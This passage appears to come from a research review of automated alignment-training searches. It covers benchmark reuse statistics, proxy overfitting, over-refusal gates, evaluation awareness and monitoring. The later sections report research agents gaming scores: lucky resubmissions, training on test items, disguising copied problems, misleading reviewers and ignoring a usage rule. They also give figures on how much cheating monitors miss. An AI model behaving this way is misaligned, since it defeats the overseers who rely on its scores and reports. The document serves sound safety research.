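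REUSE demands more, because it divides the 5% among all the comparisons that could have arisen. The search learns only which candidate, if any, the program promoted. Suppose there are $K$ candidates per round and the search has made $p$ promotions before round $t$. Those promotions could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Each history leads to $K$ new candidates. The error budget for one comparison is

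$$\delta = \frac{\alpha\, w_t\, v_p}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \quad v_p = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

The weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ spread the budget over rounds and numbers of promotions. Each set of weights sums to 1, so the budgets for all possible comparisons add up to at most $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

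With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $K$ = 8, the budget in round 1 is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. By round 50, after three promotions, there are about 9.4 million possible histories (18,424 × 512), and the budget falls to about $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$. Half of each budget goes to the coin-toss test and half to estimating the size of the gain. In round 1, a candidate would need to win 18 of 20 disagreements rather than 15.

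Sun and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect:

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the share of items on which the two systems disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the items, the results are:

| Benchmark items | Round 1 | Round 50, after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 points | 29 points |
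| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 4.0 points |

A 29-point difference is impossible because two systems that disagree on 25% of items can't differ by more than 25 points. On a 200-item benchmark at that stage, a candidate would have to win at least 48 disagreements and lose none. The large benchmark is still usable, but it would also miss most of the small refinements agents make late in a search.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of promotion rules, the evidence required for a promotion has to grow at about this rate. Their proof constructs a search that attaches a random, useless feature to each small real improvement. A promotion is then evidence that the test items happen to favour that feature. After enough promotions, the search combines the favoured features into a candidate with no real improvement. The program promotes this candidate if its rule hasn't become stricter, even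 though the search has received only yes-or-no decisions.

### REUSE in a live search

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program, for 200 rounds. The researchers repeated this 30 times with each promotion rule and used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each promotion was real. With 2,000 items in the reused evaluation set, the results for five of the eight rules were:

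| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Share false | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins, building on one of the four top systems | 429 | 89 | 20.7% | 6.7 points |
| Best score wins, building on the current system | 390 | 75 | 19.2% | 7.0 points |
| Each candidate must pass a 5% test | 193 | 4 | 2.1% | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 points |
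| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 0% | 7.0 points |

The fall from 20.7% to 0% is real, but it is weak evidence about adaptive reuse in particular. The Bonferroni rule, which does not account for adaptation, also made no false promotions, and a plain 5% test removed most of them. Ordinary luck in picking the best score seems to have caused most of the errors. The errors also did little damage. The second rule in the table made 75 false promotions, yet its final result matched that of REUSE, and its reused evaluation set overstated the final gain by only about 0.4 points. This agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that lenient acceptance need not hurt the final result.

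The comparison with Bonferroni is also uneven because only REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 separate development examples before testing them on the evaluation set. In a follow-up, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tried a version of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round, it still made no false promotions, but it made only about one promotion per run. When they weakened the screening in another experiment, the test rejected all nine candidates that were not improvements, whereas a search without the test made six false promotions in ten runs.

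For alignment teams, the screening may be the most useful part. If agents search freely on one set of items and a team tests only one candidate at a time on a closed set, $K$ falls to 1 and $t$ counts only those tests. On the fifth test, after three promotions, a 200-item benchmark can detect a gain of about 17 points. That is still coarse, but the August searches produced some gains of that size. The closed set stays closed only if people are careful too, because a researcher who sees its scores and redesigns the harness also passes information to the search.

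### Whether heavily reused benchmarks hold up

Two studies from 2019 found that repeated use had done less damage to the best-known machine-learning benchmarks than the worst case would predict. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of pictures that researchers had used for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new pictures, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

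Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set may cause little overfitting. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the effective number of attempts. Successful recipes are short, which limits how much information about the test set they can contain. Questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than questions with two. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the last one are in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

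Some of these reasons apply to alignment searches. Nearly all the August variants for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so they probably made similar mistakes, and their recipes look short enough to compress. Other protections are missing. Many alignment items have only two outcomes, such as holding firm or caving. Chance errors on a 200-item benchmark are also roughly 7 to 16 times as large as on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which have 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, so a search guided by the scores has that much more noise to follow.

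In one recent study, a very small validation set worked better than the bounds would suggest. In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) had programming agents write down lessons from about 1,000 tasks. They kept a batch of lessons only if it raised the success rate on a fixed set of 50 tasks by at least two points, using the same 50 tasks for every decision. On 100 separate tasks, agents with this check gained 14.9 points on average, compared with 0.9 without it. However, under the paper's own formula for adaptive reuse and the variance it assumes for the separate tasks, the error on even the first accepted batch could be about 14 points, which is far too large to prove that any particular batch helped.

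In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also reused 50 validation tasks to choose among successive versions of the software around a programming agent. In 15 of 18 runs, the version with the best validation score did at least as well on new tasks as the last version. But the main experiments ran for only six rounds, far less reuse than in an alignment search, and the researchers warn that the validation score can overstate performance on new tasks.

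A small benchmark can therefore remain useful for choosing between variants long after its scores have stopped being reliable measurements. It is unclear how far the August scores drifted. The selected methods did improve on held-out benchmarks, but those contained different kinds of items, so a smaller gain there could come from overfitting or from a harder test. To tell which, a team could set aside 200 of 400 items from the same benchmark before the search and score only the winner on them. If the winner scored around 60%, a gap of more than about ten points between the two halves would be hard to attribute to chance. Detecting a gap of three points would take more than 2,000 items in each half.

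## When a better benchmark score is not better behaviour

Fresh items from the same benchmark can expose a search that has overfitted its test set, but they can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Suppose a sycophancy benchmark had a million items, all of them trivia questions followed by the same polite objection. Luck would hardly affect scores on so many items, so a variant that went from 50% to 90% would have become firmer on questions of that kind. It might still give in to an angry user, or to one who is wrong about a tax return. In that case the score, which is a proxy for a property that researchers can't measure directly, would have improved much more than the property itself.

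Researchers have to test the model on something other than the benchmark to find such a gap. Chen and colleagues did this in several side experiments, some of which gave much less encouraging results than their main experiments.

### Searches with only one benchmark

In the main August searches, agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran a prompt-injection search that scored variants on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning variant closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The negative figure means training made the model worse on that benchmark.

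That was one run, so the researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same small model, each with a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. The teams proposed 1,188 variants and trained and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best variant closed 69.3% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used. For all three winners, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, with one benchmark score rising and two falling.

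These benchmarks all check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues conclude that, without running the experiment, it is hard to predict how far a gain on one will carry over to another.

The jailbreak searches also exposed a shortcut, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a jailbreak benchmark but is useless. The researchers therefore used an over-refusal gate, which required a variant to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the variants that failed this gate closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. Among the failing variants, compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%. Without the gate, the search would probably have selected one of them.

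### What several benchmarks can prevent

The usual scoring, which counts all three benchmarks together, would have caught the narrow prompt-injection winner. Its overall score would have been zero because one benchmark fell below the baseline. Even if that benchmark had also improved by 2%, the geometric mean would have been about 7% (the cube root of 0.709 × 0.02 × 0.02).

In the main jailbreak search, the benchmarks disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text to the end, using a role-play, or rewording them. The method selected there also did better than the untrained model on StrongREJECT, which that search never used for scoring. This is fairly good evidence that variety helps, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the main search had five agents instead of eight and ran only once.

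Using several benchmarks guards against a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on at least one of them. A model that refuses everything scores well on every jailbreak benchmark, so adding ten more of them would not have helped. Chen and colleagues required each benchmark for a fault to differ from the others in at least one of subject matter, item construction, scoring and format. Two benchmarks could therefore still share most of their weaknesses.

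The held-out benchmarks have a narrower purpose than their name might suggest, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that test the same mechanism as the search. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because someone instructs it to, and fixing one need not fix the other. The deception search targeted lying under pressure, so its gain on the held-out benchmarks is little evidence of how a model behaves when its operator tells it to deceive customers.

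### Auditing variants from across the ranking

Petri audits of variants from different places in the ranking suggest that a benchmark score can also be a good guide to behaviour up to a point and a poor one beyond it. Chen and colleagues ranked only variants that passed the capability gate and improved every benchmark at least slightly, and they ran 100 conversations with each variant they audited. In the full results below, 10 is the worst score.

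| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the middle variant achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. On deception, it achieved all of the winner's improvement. The bottom deception variant behaved significantly worse than the untrained model, even though it had improved on every benchmark in the search.

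The deception winner may have a small advantage that is hidden by chance. Given the intervals around the two scores, the winner could be anywhere from about 1.1 points worse than the middle variant to about 0.6 points better. Even 0.6 points is much less than the 1.6 points between the 10th percentile and the middle.

The researchers offer three explanations but say they have not run the experiments that would separate them. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, so that once a variant satisfies them, a higher score no longer corresponds to anything the audit measures. The target models may already behave about as safely as they can, given their small size and half an hour of training. Or the returns may be logarithmic, so that going from 20% to 40% of the headroom improves the audit as much as going from 40% to 80%, which would look like flattening on a chart with a linear scale.

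The limits of the models seem a better explanation for prompt injection, where the winner's 2.1 is near the best possible score, than for deception, where 5.7 leaves plenty of room for improvement. A team could test this by training the middle and top deception variants for longer on a larger model. If the top variant then did better than the middle one, small models and short training were probably hiding its advantage. If it didn't, the team would have reason to stop searching and write better benchmarks.

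### When the audit becomes the score

Fixing one fault can worsen another, and a search that scores only the first would not detect it. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches, each lasting a week and covering ten faults at once, on the open models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct respectively. Each search used twelve agents with eight chips apiece. The list of faults differed from the main study's and included self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, but not power seeking or reward hacking.

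Scoring ten faults with separate benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations per variant. The researchers used a Petri audit instead, which rated all ten faults from the same 548 conversations. They also changed the formula, because with ten faults a plain geometric mean would too often be zero. If a variant improves $k$ faults and closes a fraction $c_i$ of the headroom on each, its score is

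$$\frac{k}{10} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

multiplied by 100. A variant that closes 20% on all ten faults scores 20, as does one that closes 40% on five and leaves the rest alone. Closing 90% on a single fault earns only 9.

Four extra gates were meant to catch variants that raised this score without making the model safer. A model that babbles seems harmless to a judge, so a coherence gate checked for extremely short or repetitive replies. Another gate rejected variants that showed more signs of recognising the audit than the untrained model did. The other two rejected variants that significantly worsened any of the ten faults or refused harmless requests measurably more often than before.

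Trade-offs between the faults were small. On the 32B model, 116 of the 340 scored variants improved all ten faults, and variants triggered the gate against worsening a fault only twice. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring variant, at 48.02, failed the over-refusal gate, and the winner scored 21.61. The table shows how much headroom each of these two variants closed on six of the faults.

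| Fault | Winner | Rejected variant |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected variant did better than the winner on nine of the ten faults, all except child safety. Refusal could explain much of this, since a model that declines to engage can't flatter or lie. On the judge's over-refusal scale from 1 to 10, the rejected variant averaged 1.87 and the winner 1.05. Because these are averages over hundreds of conversations, even a small difference can reflect many needless refusals. If every needless refusal scored 5 and everything else scored 1, the rejected variant would have refused needlessly in about 22% of conversations and the winner in about 1%.

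In the 72B search, the winner scored 38.66, and all 12 rejected variants that scored higher had also failed the over-refusal gate. The four highest scorers had become worse at school mathematics too. The intervals for the refusal scores showed that both winners only just passed. One rejected 72B variant scored 42.81 and averaged 1.034 for over-refusal, compared with the winner's 1.015. Their intervals overlap, so chance could have decided which of the two passed.

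The gate may also pass a variant that needlessly refuses ordinary users. The judge rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations as the faults, not on a separate set of everyday requests, and presumably few of those conversations were harmless.

More generally, these searches left no independent test. The main study kept Petri as a separate test, but in the joint searches it supplied the score that the agents were trying to improve. The average rating across the ten faults fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one, but these falls are the same kind of evidence as gains on a benchmark used in the search. The researchers audited the variants again before reporting final scores, which reduces the role of luck, but repeating the same audit can't show whether a variant has adapted to what this auditor tends to try and what this judge tends to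 mark down. Petri should be harder to adapt to than a fixed list of questions, since an auditor can vary its approach, but nobody has measured how much harder.

The same caution applies to the 65% audit score that Claude Sonnet 5 reached on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint, because Petri guided that search too.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic had already seen this problem in its own production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test that places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

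The rate fell much further, to about 3%, when the example responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes a test worse at detecting a problem without doing much to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

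A different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the answers was again essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

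An automated search agent that saw only the test score would have ranked the two datasets about equal, and might have preferred whichever was easier to generate. The broader assessment is also better evidence for the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the original test.

Their success does not seem typical. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

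### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do well on an audit because it recognises that it is being audited, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well frontier models recognise evaluations, describes both ways that recognition can distort a result.

Models' ability to recognise tests already affects real assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. This ability grows with model size, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so the August searches on models of a few billion parameters are probably less affected than the work on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint.

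Search could unintentionally make the problem worse. If some variants behave well only when they recognise an audit, they will score well on it and rise in the ranking. The gate in the joint searches is sensible, but it relies on a judge who sees only what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into readable sentences. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a variant would pass the gate, and if the gate removed only variants that mention the test, the search would favour variants that recognise the test without mentioning it.

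There is no evidence that this happened in August, and both untrained models in the joint searches scored at or near the minimum for signs of recognition. A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In another, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. A developer could try the same adjustment on a winning variant and repeat the audit. If the score got much worse, recognition probably caused part of the gain.

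### Whether the gains survive further training

Developers rarely stop training a model after fixing a fault. They may then use reinforcement learning for coding, mathematics or long tasks, which could undo the fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would last after extensive training of this kind.

Kutasov and colleagues have more encouraging evidence from a small Claude model, which they trained on documents about Claude's constitution and then with reinforcement learning. The improvement from the documents lasted through the reinforcement learning, and the model improved further. However, the reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Rewarding the model only for finishing difficult tasks would be a harder test, and the August methods have not been tested this way either.

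### The dispute over rising numbers

These failures bear on an older disagreement about whether alignment researchers should organise their work around scores. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues for doing so in alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden faults. He complains that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and the field defers to a few senior people who disagree with one another. People who design model architectures avoid this problem because they share a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

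Marks proposes a comparable measure for auditing. Researchers plant a fault in a model and have an AI agent look for it, with and without a new tool. If the agent finds the fault more often with the tool, the tool counts as progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a related shift at Google DeepMind. Their team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where experiments can show progress.

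In a reply to Marks, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. Great advances change what scientists think is worth measuring, so nobody could have listed in advance the problems relativity would solve. Ngo thinks that if physicists after Galileo had chosen a metric to improve, they would have missed most of what followed. He wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise proxies someone else designed.

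Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that Ngo had not shown that this one is bad. It has an advantage over a jailbreak benchmark. The researchers planted the fault, so they know whether the agent has found it, and the agent can't raise its score with a shortcut equivalent to refusing every request. The metric could still mislead if planted faults are unlike real ones. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, found the proposal otherwise reasonable, but this is his main worry. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so probing their behaviour works very well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the models that concern him most.

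Good test models are also scarce. When Marks wrote, his team had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, so they had to use it both to develop their agents and to test them. He estimated that building the model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

Fabien Roger, also an alignment researcher, doubted that small increases would mean much. Progress on one capability benchmark often comes with progress on others, but he expected auditing techniques to perform very differently from one test model to the next. He would therefore care less about a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than about one that obviously solves a case nothing else could.

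The August results concern training methods rather than auditing tools, but they fit Roger's expectation better than they fit the analogy with architecture design. Large gains on one jailbreak benchmark did not carry over to others, and variants in the middle of the ranking behaved about as well in audits as those at the top. Scores helped separate poor variants from decent ones, which is useful when there are hundreds to sort, but were much less useful for choosing among the decent ones.

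Marks himself worries about relying only on planted faults. He suggests also testing auditing agents on faults discovered after a model's release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. An agent that found that fault unprompted would have detected something nobody planted, but such a test can include only faults that people eventually noticed.

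## When the research agents game the score

When the April agents worked on checking answers to math problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct and used that pattern instead of the weak teacher's labels. They scored well without learning anything about how to train a strong model from a weak one.

Cheating means raising a score in a way the researchers did not intend. When an AI does this, researchers also call it reward hacking. It doesn't require breaking a written rule or intending to deceive anyone.

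### Shortcuts nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues saw something similar on the coding task. They collected solutions from many language models so that one model's style would not reveal the labels. The agents found a way to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and identified which groups tended to be correct. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, recovered correct labels from the scoring service's responses, and ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

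In the April task, running a program to find out whether it worked counted as cheating, though on most projects a researcher would welcome it. The task stood in for a future in which people can't check a stronger model's answers, and a method that depends on checking them would be useless there. What counts as cheating therefore depends on the purpose of the experiment, which makes it hard to write a complete set of rules in advance. The researchers had tried to close off shortcuts, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. But none of them foresaw what the agents did, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the environment.

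Some of the shortcuts also passed an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differs systematically from the training data. The researchers took the math test problems from a different competition, and for code they trained on easy to medium problems and tested on harder ones. The shortcuts presumably still worked because the most frequent answer is also a good guess on new problems. A test set can look different from the training set and still share the flaw an agent exploits. The researchers therefore ran their main search on chat replies, where shortcuts had proved harder to find.

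### Training on the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more ordinary goal, which was to train a small base model (one that has only learned to predict text) to do well on a given benchmark. Each agent had up to ten hours on one chip. The agents could use any public data except the benchmark's test items, and they had to train the model they were given. A judge model audited the code, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

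The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the rules, but an audit of newly tested agents produced 23 flags across five agents for contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. Some agents had loaded the benchmark and trained on it, or copied its questions into data they labelled as synthetic. Others studied the items the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. More subtly, some used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the benchmark, which could easily happen by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems and left everything else the same, which is much harder to explain innocently. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training, submitted a ready-made model, and admitted this in a note in its code.

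Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, which is plausible but only weakly supported by their data. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. Some of the other agents had only 28 runs, and so fewer chances to be flagged. The judge can also miss contamination or flag legitimate work.

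In one long session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with a particular paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service anyway and did not mention the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see. Short sessions, like those in the August harness, should make this kind of lapse less likely.

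These agents also had easier access to the test than the August agents did. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of reward hacking in machine-learning tasks, each agent received an evaluation file that scored its model on the benchmark's test set.

### What the August monitors caught

By August, Chen and colleagues expected the agents to cheat. Two monitors checked each proposal before training, and a third reviewed each trajectory after the run. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and results.

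Trajectories are too long for a model to read at once, so the software cuts each one into equal chunks. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 rates every chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A chunk gets a 3 if the agent considers a shortcut but rejects it, a 4 if the agent clearly attempts one, even if it fails, and a 5 if the agent carries out the cheat. Any chunk rated 4 or higher flags the whole trajectory, which Claude Opus 4.8 then reviews in full.

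This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 variants, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some attempts fit more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and none became a reported winner.

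One agent accurately described resubmission in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the standard error of the overall score is three points of headroom, the better of two scores overstates the method's quality by 1.7 points on average, and the best of ten by 4.6. The same selection bias can arise unintentionally, but here the agent produces it on purpose. The code check can't prevent it because the code has nothing wrong with it.

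Another agent planned to train on data resembling the instruction-following test and to describe its formatting rules to the monitor as generic. That test is part of the capability gate, so agents may try to game the checks for side effects as well as the safety score.

The August study and the one by Rank and colleagues both found roughly one case for every 60 to 70 hours the agents had available. Rank and colleagues flagged Opus 4.6 in a much larger share of runs (14%), but their runs could last ten hours, while an August variant took at most about an hour and a half. Most of the August cases were re-runs, which Rank and colleagues did not count, so the August agents seem to have tampered with training data less often.

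### What monitors miss

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a monitor overlooks. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 trajectories in which agents cheat while doing machine-learning research. A typical trajectory has 264 commands, and in the median case only one of them is part of the cheat. The monitor has to identify the exact commands involved.

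The agents cheated on their own in 41 trajectories. They rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and they mostly used a few familiar tricks, so the researchers created the other 128 cases artificially. A language model inserted cheating commands into a real trajectory and then changed the later results to match. Two other models checked each case, and people decided where the models disagreed. The inserted cheats include inventing results, altering scoring code, training on test data and leaving out bad outcomes.

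Li and colleagues measured a monitor's recall, the share of cheating commands that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged commands that are cheating. If a trajectory has one cheating command and the monitor flags both that command and a legitimate one, recall is 100% and precision is 50%.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
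| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was also the August reviewer. As an illustration, if the August process found 55% of the cheating variants and all 39 confirmed cases were real, the true number would be about 71, or 4.4%. Noticing that something is wrong in a trajectory is easier than naming the command, and reading in chunks may have helped the August monitors. HackBench could also make monitors look better than they are. Its natural cases were added only after GPT-5.6 Sol had spotted something suspicious, so cheating that current models tend to overlook is probably missing from it.

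HackBench has no honest trajectories, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor flags an agent that did nothing wrong. With 1,600 variants, a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean about 32 wrongly flagged variants, nearly as many as the confirmed August cases. The second, full review is important because a detected rate is a lower bound only if the detected cases are real.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

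The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied what agents do over a whole run. Each run used four to six Claude agents and typically lasted about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. A held-out metric scored every finding, and the agents could see the leaderboard and read one another's work.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the missing ones when given the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed problems that the researcher had missed, although they did not ruin the run. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had ignored the public test and optimised directly against the held-out metric. A third had decided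 that this metric was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies in a row to exploit the noise.

In another run, the team asked the agents for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, that would survive later fine-tuning. The first solutions already got the maximum score, so the agents wrote harder tests of their own and used them to find a way to plant backdoors that random fine-tuning did not remove. The team considers this by far its most successful run. When it repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again concluded that the metric was useless and built stronger tests.

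The last task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions. A language model judged the post. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, because the agents had worked out how the judge scored and kept resubmitting the same post in the hope of a better mark. The researchers asked for real research, but the agents mostly stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different Claude model had much the same result.

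The team's explanation is that agents with no score left to gain were free to pursue the purpose of the task. Three tasks can't establish this, since they differed in much more than the metric. For example, a backdoor is easy to test by attacking it, but nobody has a good test for a persuasive blog post. The team also acknowledges that telling agents which conclusion to argue for may have suggested that misrepresentation was acceptable. A more informative experiment would run the backdoor task twice, with the saturated metric and with a harder one, and compare the research.

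One agent in the blog post returned to real work after it restarted with a fresh context, and began collecting posts from a research forum to analyse. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to gaming the score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found similar persistence in models that played ten word-guessing games in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. The models often needed several games to discover the trick, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Clearing an agent's memory may break the habit, though apparently not for long if the incentive remains.

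### Asking an agent what it is doing

Arcadia Impact found most of this by asking the agents what they were trying to achieve. Its researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and question the copy, so the original is not disturbed. A judge model rates the answer and the agent's behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). The agents often openly said they were chasing the score. The check-ins also revealed stretches of real work in a run that the researcher had dismissed.

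The agents' frankness in these runs does not guarantee that agents will be frank elsewhere, and the team warns that an agent can lie. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) says that models did not reliably admit cheating when asked and often did not reason about it in writing. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that the five models tested described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. An agent may be open about resubmitting copies because it sees nothing wrong with that, and much less open about breaking a rule.

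The question can also influence the answer, because an agent asked whether it is pursuing the researcher's real goal can guess which reply the researcher would like. Its submissions are better evidence. Ten nearly identical submissions in a row are suspicious whatever the agent says about them, and a simple program can detect the repetition.

### What each defence stops

Keeping the test data where agents can't read it prevents them from copying the answers. Having them submit a trained model instead of predictions makes it much harder to recover labels from the scores. Neither measure stops agents from resubmitting or from imitating a public benchmark whose format they already know.

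A monitor that reads the agents' code can enforce rules on training data when violations are obvious, such as loading test items or copying a stronger model's answers. It is less effective when the violation is a matter of degree. For example, a sycophancy method has to train on examples of users stating false beliefs, and any good sycophancy benchmark contains similar examples. One agent in August noticed this overlap and planned to vary its phrasing until it could defend the data as generic. No such attempt reached a top three in August, which suggests either that the monitor worked or that the attempts gained little.

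Repeated runs remove the reward for resubmitting a variant until it gets a lucky score. A leaderboard could also use the average of each variant's scores instead of the best one, which takes no extra compute. But an agent could then make a trivial change and call the result a new variant. Retraining the finalists with new seeds removes the benefit of doing that too. Repetition doesn't help when a method exploits a shortcut in the data, because the shortcut raises the score on every run.

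Wen and colleagues recommend guarding against those shortcuts by testing on several domains during the search and on entirely new datasets afterwards. This is the only one of the four defences that can expose a trick nobody has thought of, provided the new data does not share the pattern the trick relies on. It also takes the most work, because people have to build the datasets and each use makes them less new. Failure on the new data does not prove that a method gamed the score, since a legitimate method may also depend on the data it was developed on.

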